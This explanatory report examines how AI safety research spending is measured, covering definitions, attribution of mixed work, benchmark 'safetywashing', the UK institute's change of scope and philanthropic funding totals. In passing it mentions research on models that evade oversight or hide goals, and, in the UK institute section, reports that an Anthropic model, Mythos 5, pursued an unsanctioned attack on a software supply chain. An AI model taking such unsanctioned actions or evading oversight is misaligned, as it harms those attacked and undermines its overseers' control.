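# Measuring how much is really spent on AI safety research

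## What a figure for safety spending is made of

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. AI companies, universities and non-profit groups do this research, and governments and charities fund much of the work done outside the companies. Ministers, campaigners and the companies all give figures for the effort, either as a sum of money or as a percentage of some budget. People can honestly give very different figures for the same work because they count different things.

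A researcher who looks inside a language model for signs that it is misleading its users is doing what almost anyone would call safety research. One who finds a way to train an equally good model on half as many chips is doing capability research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. A third researcher trains a model to follow instructions more exactly. This makes the model safer, because it does fewer things that nobody asked for, and customers will also pay more for it. Research that serves both safety and capability is mixed work, and it causes most of the difficulties discussed below.

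### Five choices behind one number

Any figure for safety spending depends on five choices, whether or not they are stated. The first is a definition of safety research, and people disagree about how broad it should be. The second is a unit, which might be dollars, staff, published papers or compute (the computing power that companies use to train, test and run their models). The third is an attribution rule, which determines how much of a mixed project's cost counts as safety. The fourth is a baseline, which is either the total used to calculate safety's share or the past level above which spending counts as new. The fifth is who, if anyone, checks the result.

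Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on AI research: $40 million on work that serves safety alone, $120 million on mixed work and $840 million on capability research. The company sorts the projects itself, counts half of the mixed work as safety, divides by the research budget and announces that 10 percent of its research spending goes to safety. The table below shows how that figure changes when one choice changes at a time and the work stays the same.

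| Choice that changes | What happens instead | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company counts as described above | 10% |
| Definition | It leaves out $20 million of safety-only work on biased outputs | 8% |
| Unit | It counts researchers: of 1,000, 90 do safety alone and 180 do mixed work | 18% |
| Unit | It counts compute: safety alone takes 2% and mixed work 6% | 5% |
| Attribution rule | It counts none of the mixed work | 4% |
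| Attribution rule | It counts all of the mixed work | 16% |
| Baseline | It divides by the whole company's spending of $4 billion | 2.5% |
| Who checks | An auditor finds no safety purpose in $30 million of the mixed work | 8.5% |

Nobody in this example made a false claim, except about the projects the auditor rejected. The estimates still range from 2.5 to 18 percent, and changing two choices at once would widen the range.

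The baseline also matters when somebody asks whether safety spending has grown. Suppose the company counted none of its mixed work last year and counts half of it this year, with every project unchanged. Its reported total rises from $40 million to $100 million. This is relabelling, which means moving existing spending into a favoured category without changing the work. The auditor, by contrast, found over-reporting, which means reporting more in a category than the category's definition allows. People over-report by mistake as well as on purpose.

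In September 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, posted *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic tracked compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But the company also cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, so the compute share does not directly show how much effort goes into safety overall, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share may therefore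 make the effort look smaller than it is, even though outsiders can check compute more easily than most other inputs.

The 6 percent is also a share of research compute only. Anthropic runs many chips to serve customers, so the share of its total compute would be lower. The estimate covers a single week and comes from Anthropic itself, though the company said it planned to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor such numbers.

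### Why the number has started to matter

For years people used figures for safety spending mainly in arguments, but in 2026 they began to propose rules that depend on them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recounts that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support tools for pacing the field. Pacing means deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September.

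Many later plans would move resources from one category to another. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors to verify the reports. IFP, a think tank, would set thresholds for severe risk from automated AI research. Incentives to shift resources towards safety work or wider use of existing AI would apply only if a company crossed one. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project, Lifland's research group, has also proposed minimum compute shares for safety research, called compute floors.

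The group's more detailed scheme, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), includes a hypothetical example of what a company might publish. Capability research takes 64 percent of the company's compute, and serving customers takes 19 percent. Research that does not advance capabilities takes 4 percent, and another 4 percent runs safeguard classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. The remaining compute includes 7 percent that sits idle. Safety's share is 4 percent of all compute if only research counts, about 6 percent if that research is measured as a share of research compute, and 8 percent of all compute if the classifiers count too. If a law required 5 percent, the company would fall short on the first measure and comply on the other two.

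### The call for one-third

The best-known demand for a fixed share came earlier, in a short paper on the risks of advanced AI released in late October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Insurance Journal described the group that released it as three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen leading AI academics. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

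The later version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), called on "major tech companies and public funders" to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget", which it describes as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", towards the research problems it lists and towards "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The earlier 2023 wording, as VentureBeat reported it, addressed companies and governments in general and named only safety and ethical use as the purpose. The later version narrowed the audience slightly and tied the money to a list of research areas.

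The list helps with the definition, but it is broad. It includes methods for understanding a model's inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, work on bias, and tools for defending society against cyberattacks and biological threats. "Ethical use" is broader still and need not be research; a company could plausibly count its content moderation under it. The authors also did not explain what belongs in an "AI R&D budget", which is a serious gap because a single purchase of chips may serve both research and customers.

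They gave no rule for attributing mixed work, though their own list needs one. The list includes robustness, meaning that a model behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations, and they observed that some aspects of it improve as models get larger. The text leaves open whether part of the cost of a larger model then counts as robustness research. Their call also doesn't specify a baseline year or who would do the checking.

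The aside about capability funding doesn't quite fit the arithmetic either. If a company gives one-third of its budget to safety and the rest to capabilities, safety gets half as much as capabilities. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else. According to The Logic, Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would give safety half of the combined budget.

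It would be unfair to press these objections too hard, because the paper was making a point about scale in a few pages. Its evidence was an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. If the true share of money is anywhere near that, no quibble over definitions would bring it up to a third. But a count of papers doesn't measure budgets, so a finance minister can't use it to work out how far the budget is from a third. The sentence works well enough as an appeal, but it leaves out most of what someone would need to comply with it as a rule.

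No government or large AI company appears to have adopted the one-third share since. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety research a few months before the paper came out, but it used its own baseline. Three years after the paper, campaigners were still asking for fixed shares, though smaller ones. In November 2026, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) asked companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a set score on an index of overall ability. The figure comes from nuclear power, where, by ptd's reading, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. The author calls the demand "obviously, not enough" but defends it as something that could actually happen.

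Experts do generally agree that leading AI companies should assign a sizeable share of their staff to safety. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 specialists between April and May 2023, of whom 51 replied. It asked whether they agreed that "a significant fraction of employees" at these companies should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities. (Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend.) Of the respondents, 37 strongly agreed (72.5 percent), 12 somewhat agreed (23.5 percent), 2 were neutral and nobody disagreed. Those who worked at such companies, about half the sample, were nearly as favourable as the rest.

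That is close to unanimity, but the phrase respondents were rating contained no number. Someone who thought 10 percent of staff was enough and someone who wanted half could both tick "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues thought the abstract wording of their statements had probably raised agreement across the whole survey. The item is good evidence that specialists in 2023 wanted safety to have a substantial share of staff, but it is not evidence for one-third or any other specific figure.

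### Money in, safety out

Even an exact, audited total with all these gaps closed would measure only what goes into safety research. If chip prices double, a company can spend twice as much on safety compute and run the same experiments. If a team finds a cheap test that catches a dangerous flaw, spending may fall while the systems get safer. In the paper where they called for a third, Bengio and colleagues claimed only that more research may help, and acknowledged that some of the problems may need leaps of progress and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time.

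Economists can build a link between input and result into a model. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the later risk of catastrophe. Shifting compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a less pessimistic starting assumption. Those results depend on an assumption about how much safety each unit of compute produces, which nobody has measured. Gan also finds little loss from fixing a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works, except when the work is mixed, meaning that it also advances capability.

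Inputs are still worth counting, partly because results are hard to observe. A total close to zero is quite informative, much more so than a large one, because little research happens without funding.

### The pull towards a wider category

When spending in a category brings praise, money or compliance with a law, the people who report it benefit from defining the category more broadly. Suppose a new law required the invented company to spend 15 percent of its research budget on safety, and it reported only 10 percent. It could move $50 million out of capability research, which would annoy its investors and slow its next model. Or it could count all of its mixed work instead of half and report 16 percent without moving any staff. Its lawyers could defend the second option in good faith, because the mixed work does have a safety purpose. Individual teams have the same incentive if a safety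 label makes it easier to get chips. Aid donors who tag their projects as climate finance have faced similar pressure for years.

It is hard to tell how far AI companies already do this, since they publish so little that outsiders could compare. People who design pacing rules assume that companies will. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defines the work that a rule would restrict, and requires the definition to hold up even when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the full version of the scheme with the specimen disclosure, argues that its own basic reporting method would not be robust enough under such pressure, and proposes further audits.

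Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, treating everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all their requirements. Nobody could game it, but a company would get no credit for real safety research and would have less reason to do any. Their own proposal is looser, but they would still rather class harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They suggest that the exemption for narrow safety work could be dropped if the boundary proves too hard to police. A safety total based on their proposal would probably be too low, while one that a company draws up for its own publicity is likely to be too high.

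## Where safety research ends and capability research begins

No authority decides which research counts as AI safety. Funders, governments and researchers who count papers have each written definitions for their own purposes, and these fall into roughly three groups. A narrow definition covers only work to stop people losing control of AI systems and to prevent the catastrophes that could follow. A middle definition adds robustness, safeguards against misuse and tests for dangerous abilities. A broad definition also includes some or all of fairness, content moderation, privacy and information security.

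### Who uses which definition

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and funds outside research, and it defines alignment narrowly when awarding grants. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, its grant programme, the Alignment Project, accepts only work on two challenges: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that never attempt them. The institute's own alignment team has a similar focus, which UK AISI describes as systems that could cause "egregious harm" while acting outside human control. UK AISI lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the project's backers. They accept this narrow scope for the project's grants but may use a different one when accounting for their own spending.

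Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a middle definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on building systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks", and found 80 published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 percent dealt with human feedback, 24 percent with interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), 13 percent with robustness and 11 percent with tests for dangerous abilities. They left out protection against model theft, fixes for systems already in use, and defences elsewhere in society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* draws a similar line for the 2023 summit, naming misuse and loss of control as the two subjects and setting wider social risks apart.

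The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that tracks published research, uses a broad definition. *How we define AI safety* defines safety research as work to make AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This includes work on bias, fairness, explainability, robustness, monitoring and even the training of users. ETO staff labelled sample articles by hand and used the labels to build a classifier that sorts the rest.

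ETO calls this definition "broad by design", yet it leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, along with the use of AI to detect computer intrusions, and it doesn't mention content moderation. A company that counted all of those would be going further than ETO, but it could still quote a published definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, defines AI safety as any endeavour to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems, which covers nearly all protective work.

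### Four kinds of work that are hard to place

Training on human feedback causes the most trouble for classification because there is so much of it. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, as Delaney and colleagues note, but it also makes models more helpful to customers. It accounts for 31 of their 80 papers. Excluding those papers would raise interpretability's share from 24 to 39 percent.

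Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also classified training on human and AI feedback as alignment when they sorted company and university papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took the opposite view, arguing that because users prefer smarter models, training a model on users' preferences about summaries or code may largely make it smarter. Each view fits some of the work. Tuning a model to write the code customers like is product development, but Delaney and colleagues put it in the same category as research on how people could supervise a model whose work they can no longer check, which has a much better claim to count as safety research.

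An interpretability project that searches a model for hidden goals counts as safety research under all three definitions. But engineers can use the same tools to find out why a model fails at arithmetic, and a company may want them in order to comply with rules that require explainable decisions. These projects differ in purpose, which an accountant can't determine from the tools they use.

With monitoring, the main difficulty is deciding whether the work is research at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika list monitoring as one of four areas of safety research, alongside robustness, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers risks from the wider setting in which people use AI. Developing a better detector of malicious use is clearly safety research. Running that detector on every customer's conversation is a large operating cost. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company used as much compute on its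 classifiers as on all its research that did not advance capabilities.

For security spending, the question is instead whether the company would have spent the money anyway. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can strip out its safeguards, so protecting the weights reduces danger, but it also protects the company's most valuable trade secret. Delaney and colleagues classed work against theft as governance and left it out of their count. A year earlier, British officials had included insecure weights among the subjects for their new institute to evaluate.

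### Does the work shift the balance?

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed settling such cases by looking at how the work changes a model. Suppose a researcher starts with model A and develops two others from it. Model B does better than A on some measure of safety and is no more capable. Model C also does better on safety but is more capable in general. B is plainly safer than A, but C might not be, since a more capable model can avoid some accidents and can also do more damage in the wrong hands. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra ability a "capabilities externality".

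They therefore asked researchers to measure both a method's effect on its safety goal, such as how well a model spots unfamiliar inputs, and its effect on things that go along with general capability, such as accuracy in recognising ordinary images. Work counts as a differential safety improvement if it improves the balance between the two, and more cautious researchers can aim for no capability gain at all. Their example was anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tended to be better at it, but some methods improved detection without making the model more accurate.

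Some researchers would object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can leave the rest of the field to supply the capability. That answer works better for a university than for a leading AI company, which funds both safety and capability research from the same budget. Hendrycks and Mazeika were equally unconvinced by companies that say they must win the race because their motives are good. They doubted that anyone could reliably hold a lead, and thought extra resources might do more good in safety research.

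The harder problem is that safety and capability gains have no common unit. If a method adds five points on a truthfulness test and two on a mathematics test, somebody has to decide how many points of mathematics a point of truthfulness is worth. Comparing the gains gives a clear answer only when capability stays flat or falls. For example, *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training restored the safe behaviour that reasoning models had lost, but lowered their reasoning accuracy. Such work easily counts as safety research, and companies have the least commercial reason to fund it, so the comparison is more useful for judging budgets than its vagueness suggests.

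### Measuring how far safety scores follow capability

Two years later Hendrycks was part of a larger group that tried to measure the overlap. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions or tasks that researchers use to show progress on safety, mostly measure general ability. They used "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Their procedure had five steps.

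1. They took 26 chat models with downloadable weights, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and collected their scores on 12 general tests of reasoning, common sense, mathematics, medicine and other knowledge.
2. They rescaled the scores on each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominated because of its scale.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. That sum became each model's capability score, and it captured 70.8 percent of the variation.
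4. They collected the same models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing some so that higher always meant safer.
5. They ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one reverses the other.

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40 percent as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. The general AI tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Most results changed little when they separately analyzed 27 base models, which have not yet had chat training.

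| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
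| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy on one general test) |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise those scores simply by training a bigger model. Scores on the QuALITY benchmark, for example, had a 91.6 percent correlation with training compute. Other benchmarks had strong negative correlations, meaning that more capable models did worse. A weak model looks safe on the weapons test, for instance, because it knows little biology.

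Small choices in measurement can change the answer completely, as the case of calibration shows. When a well-calibrated model reports 70 percent confidence, it is right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. If c is the model's confidence and p(c) is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score has two parts (E means the average over all answers):

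Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

Only the part of the Brier score before the plus sign measures calibration. The rest falls as a model becomes highly accurate. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.24 if it assigns 60 percent confidence to its answers, and 0.09 if it assigns 90 percent, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between accuracy and the Brier score among chat models. The correlation was 20.1 percent for the calibration error in the table, which uses only the part before the plus sign.

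Ren and colleagues also gave an example of safetywashing by a large company. Half of the questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, cannot be answered from the text provided, to test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The other half come with the missing facts, and the benchmark's creators meant them only as a comparison. Scores on that half had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind, among others, reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues suggested three causes of the wider problem, without quantifying them: people assume that whatever a safety team does is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe capability work as safety to win grants.

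### What later studies found

All 26 chat models date from 2024 or earlier, and eight belong to one family, Qwen 1.5. Researchers have since tested newer models and other kinds of safety, with mixed results.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act by using tools. In one of these, R-Judge, models label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both labels, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records correctly labelled safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 across 20 models, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine. They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models on R-Judge's headline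 score.

*PropensityBench* (2025) points to a looser link. Its safety score, which is 100 minus a score for how prone a model is to unsafe behaviour, had a correlation of only about 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the worst safety scores. This fits Ren and colleagues' observation that tests of moral knowledge tracked capability while tests of behaviour did not. But researchers evidently disagree about whether LMArena, the best-known leaderboard, measures capability or alignment. *PropensityBench* uses it to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues included it, under its old name, among their *alignment* benchmarks.

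Safety is also not a single quantity that can be compared with capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. One underlying factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models, and three explained 77 percent. The three were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Of the benchmarks covered by *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 79 percent give their result as a pass or fail rate that ignores how serious a failure would be.

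Ren and colleagues' main warning, that a rising safety score may only reflect a more capable model, holds up. Their individual percentages are less reliable because they depend on the metric and the models, so anyone who wanted to use them in 2026 would have to measure them again.

### From benchmarks to budgets

Even up-to-date correlations would not show which of a company's projects are safety research and which are capability research. The 81.2 percent correlation for TruthfulQA means that models that were good at most things usually did well on TruthfulQA too. It doesn't show whether a particular $5 million project made a model more truthful by teaching it more facts or by training it to admit ignorance. To find out, someone would have to apply the project's method to one model and compare the results before and after.

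Much safety research has no suitable benchmark either. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) because they found no well-established tests for them. Interpretability research made up nearly a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and most of it would go unclassified. A failed project improves no score, but the company still spent money on it, and managers have to label projects before they know the results. There is also no sensible way to convert a correlation into dollars. LMArena's correlation with capability was 62.1 percent, but that doesn't mean the other 37.9 percent of a project's cost should count as safety spending.

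The tests could still help an auditor assess mixed work. If a company cites gains on a benchmark that closely tracks capability to justify a safety label, the auditor could ask for Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements on the same starting model. A project that improved safety without changing general ability would count in full. One that improved both would stay in the mixed category, where the attribution rule applies, and one that improved only general ability would not count. This would take time and compute, so it makes sense mainly for the few largest projects. Grant-makers could ask applicants for the same measurements. Tax offices face a similar problem when they decide which research qualifies for relief. Some people would avoid classification by giving credit only for work that companies publish.

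### Eight projects under three definitions

Suppose a company spends $400 million on eight projects. If a project fits a given definition of safety research, the company counts all of its spending on that project, or half if the project is human-feedback training. The table shows how much each project adds to the safety total, in millions of dollars.

| Project | Cost | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
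| Detecting models that try to evade oversight | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Interpretability research on hidden goals | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Testing for help with weapons and cyberattacks | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Making models harder to jailbreak | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Training on human feedback | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Fairness, privacy and content moderation | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
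| Training larger models more efficiently | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **400** | **20** | **70** | **120** |
| **Safety share** | | **5%** | **17.5%** | **30%** |

The broad share is six times the narrow one, though both use the same projects, costs, attribution rule and baseline. The largest differences come from the hard cases of human feedback and security. Together these add $60 million, half of the broad total, and the company would probably pay for most of both even if nobody cared about safety.

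A company that wanted a better figure could go further and count all of its human-feedback training. The broad share would then rise to 37.5 percent, above the one-third that Bengio and colleagues called for, while the narrow share would stay at 5 percent. Under ETO's version of a broad definition, the security project would probably drop out, because theft of a model isn't a failure of the model to do its job. That would leave a broad share of at most 22.5 percent with half of the feedback work counted. The narrow share also depends on how projects are classified. It would fall to 3 percent if the real purpose of the small interpretability project were to explain loan decisions to regulators.

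### How the British institute changed its scope

Governments can redraw these lines too, as Britain did in February 2025. Its institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a broad remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The science department's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for testing: abilities that criminals or attackers could use, effects on society (including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The paper also put safety and security in scope.

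On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle insisted in it that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That may be a fair account of what the staff were doing, but it is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which had listed bias among the first things to test.

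Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) attributes the new name to a "broader mandate". Both views have some basis, because the institute dropped its work on bias and took on more work on crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. The research areas in UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* now cover cyberattacks, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, manipulation of people and the resilience of society. This is roughly the middle definition with some social risks added. The institute also still works on loss of control. In October 2026 it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software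 supply chain.

The government continued to work on bias outside the institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge and its programme on AI assurance. Under a broad definition of safety research, those programmes have to be added to the institute's budget, while under a narrow one the institute's work on crime has to be taken out. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish the department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute is now in the Cabinet Office, so the science department's accounts would show British safety spending falling to zero even though the same researchers were still working.

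## Adding up grants and public programmes

Much of the money that foundations and governments give for safety research is on public record. Foundations list grants in online databases, and governments publish budgets. Calculating a total involves selecting the entries that fit a definition of safety, removing double-counted money and assigning each remaining amount to a year.

Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* is a typical database entry. Its headings list the recipient (FAR.AI, a non-profit research group), the amount ($1.8 million) and the award date (April 2024). The grant covers two years and supports events and outreach, but those details appear only in the description underneath. Anyone who copied just the headings into a spreadsheet would record $1.8 million of safety research in 2024 and nothing in 2025.

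Funders also report money at different stages. A plan is what a funder expects to give, a commitment is money it has promised, and a disbursement is money it has paid out. The recipient may then take months or years to spend the money on research.

### The early counts

Histories of the field often start from a figure of about $9 million for 2017. It comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. The figure was a forecast made at the start of that year, and the author called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". The table gives $9.09 million, while the text gives $10.5 million. Most of the gap is probably due to a training charity whose entry is blank in the table, but for which the author elsewhere assumed $1 million. The 2016 estimate of $6.56 million is a better starting point.

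CEA used a narrow definition of safety, covering only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, but it counted much more than research. Of the $9.09 million total, $5.66 million went to technical work and the rest to strategy, ethics and outreach. The technical figure included $2.1 million for researchers at companies, based on the author's rough estimate of $300,000 each. Without the companies, technical research came to $3.56 million, about half of the remaining total.

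CEA's count was more careful about timing than many later ones, because CEA tried to record money when the work took place. For one large set of grants awarded in 2015, it assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later, since money moves slowly through university offices.

By 2022 the sums were much larger. An overview compiled the following year put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $73 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund's at $5 million. It also included about $32 million, more than a quarter of the $117 million total, from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Recipients may never have received some of the money that fund had promised.

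### Funder by funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the organisations they work in. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Adding up its published grants under two wider headings gives about $400 million for 2025.

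The table sets its figures beside those of other funders. Many of the smaller entries are estimates pieced together from public statements.

| Funder | 2025, $ millions | What the 2025 figure is | 2026, $ millions | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | Commitments | Over 1,000 | Plan, partly committed |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over 60 | Money directed, including other donors' | About 350 | Projection from the first half |
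| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34 | Recommended grants | 20–40 | Plan |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | Estimated giving | 100 | Plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | Commitments | 20 | Estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | Yearly average of money raised | Unknown | |
| Manifund | 6 | Estimated grants | 6 | Projection from the first half |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | Rough estimate | Unknown | |
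| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | No safety grants identified | 250 | Guess from its announcements |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | Not yet open | 20 | Plan |

The 2025 column adds up to about $500 million and the 2026 column to nearly $1.8 billion. None of the larger entries is clearly money paid out. One of the few published figures for money paid out covers a single fund at Longview, which advises wealthy donors and makes its own grants. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months but paid out $11.1 million, to 18 organisations. Some of them do communications and advocacy, so the $11.1 million is not a total for research alone.

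Longview's 2026 figure is much less reliable. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year. One large gift in the spring would distort this projection. Giving beyond 2026 is even harder to predict because, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the next wave of money depends on AI companies' stock-market listings.

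Smaller funders hardly change the total. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that a fund backed by the AI industry awarded more than $5 million to 11 recipients. The charity Founders Pledge directed just over $1 million in six months to projects on the risks of advanced AI, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*.

### How much of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for safety?

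The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could add very different amounts to a safety total depending on whether its assets, plans, commitments or payments are counted. Its stake in the company, which is wealth rather than spending, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes a plan to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and health "in the years ahead", and over $1 billion across several programmes within a year. By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

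Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has described are unrelated to safety research. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 non-profits sharing $50 million to explore how AI could help with local services, the arts and journalism. An earlier round of this community fund probably accounts for most of the $41 million the foundation awarded in 2025, which is why the table has a zero for that year.

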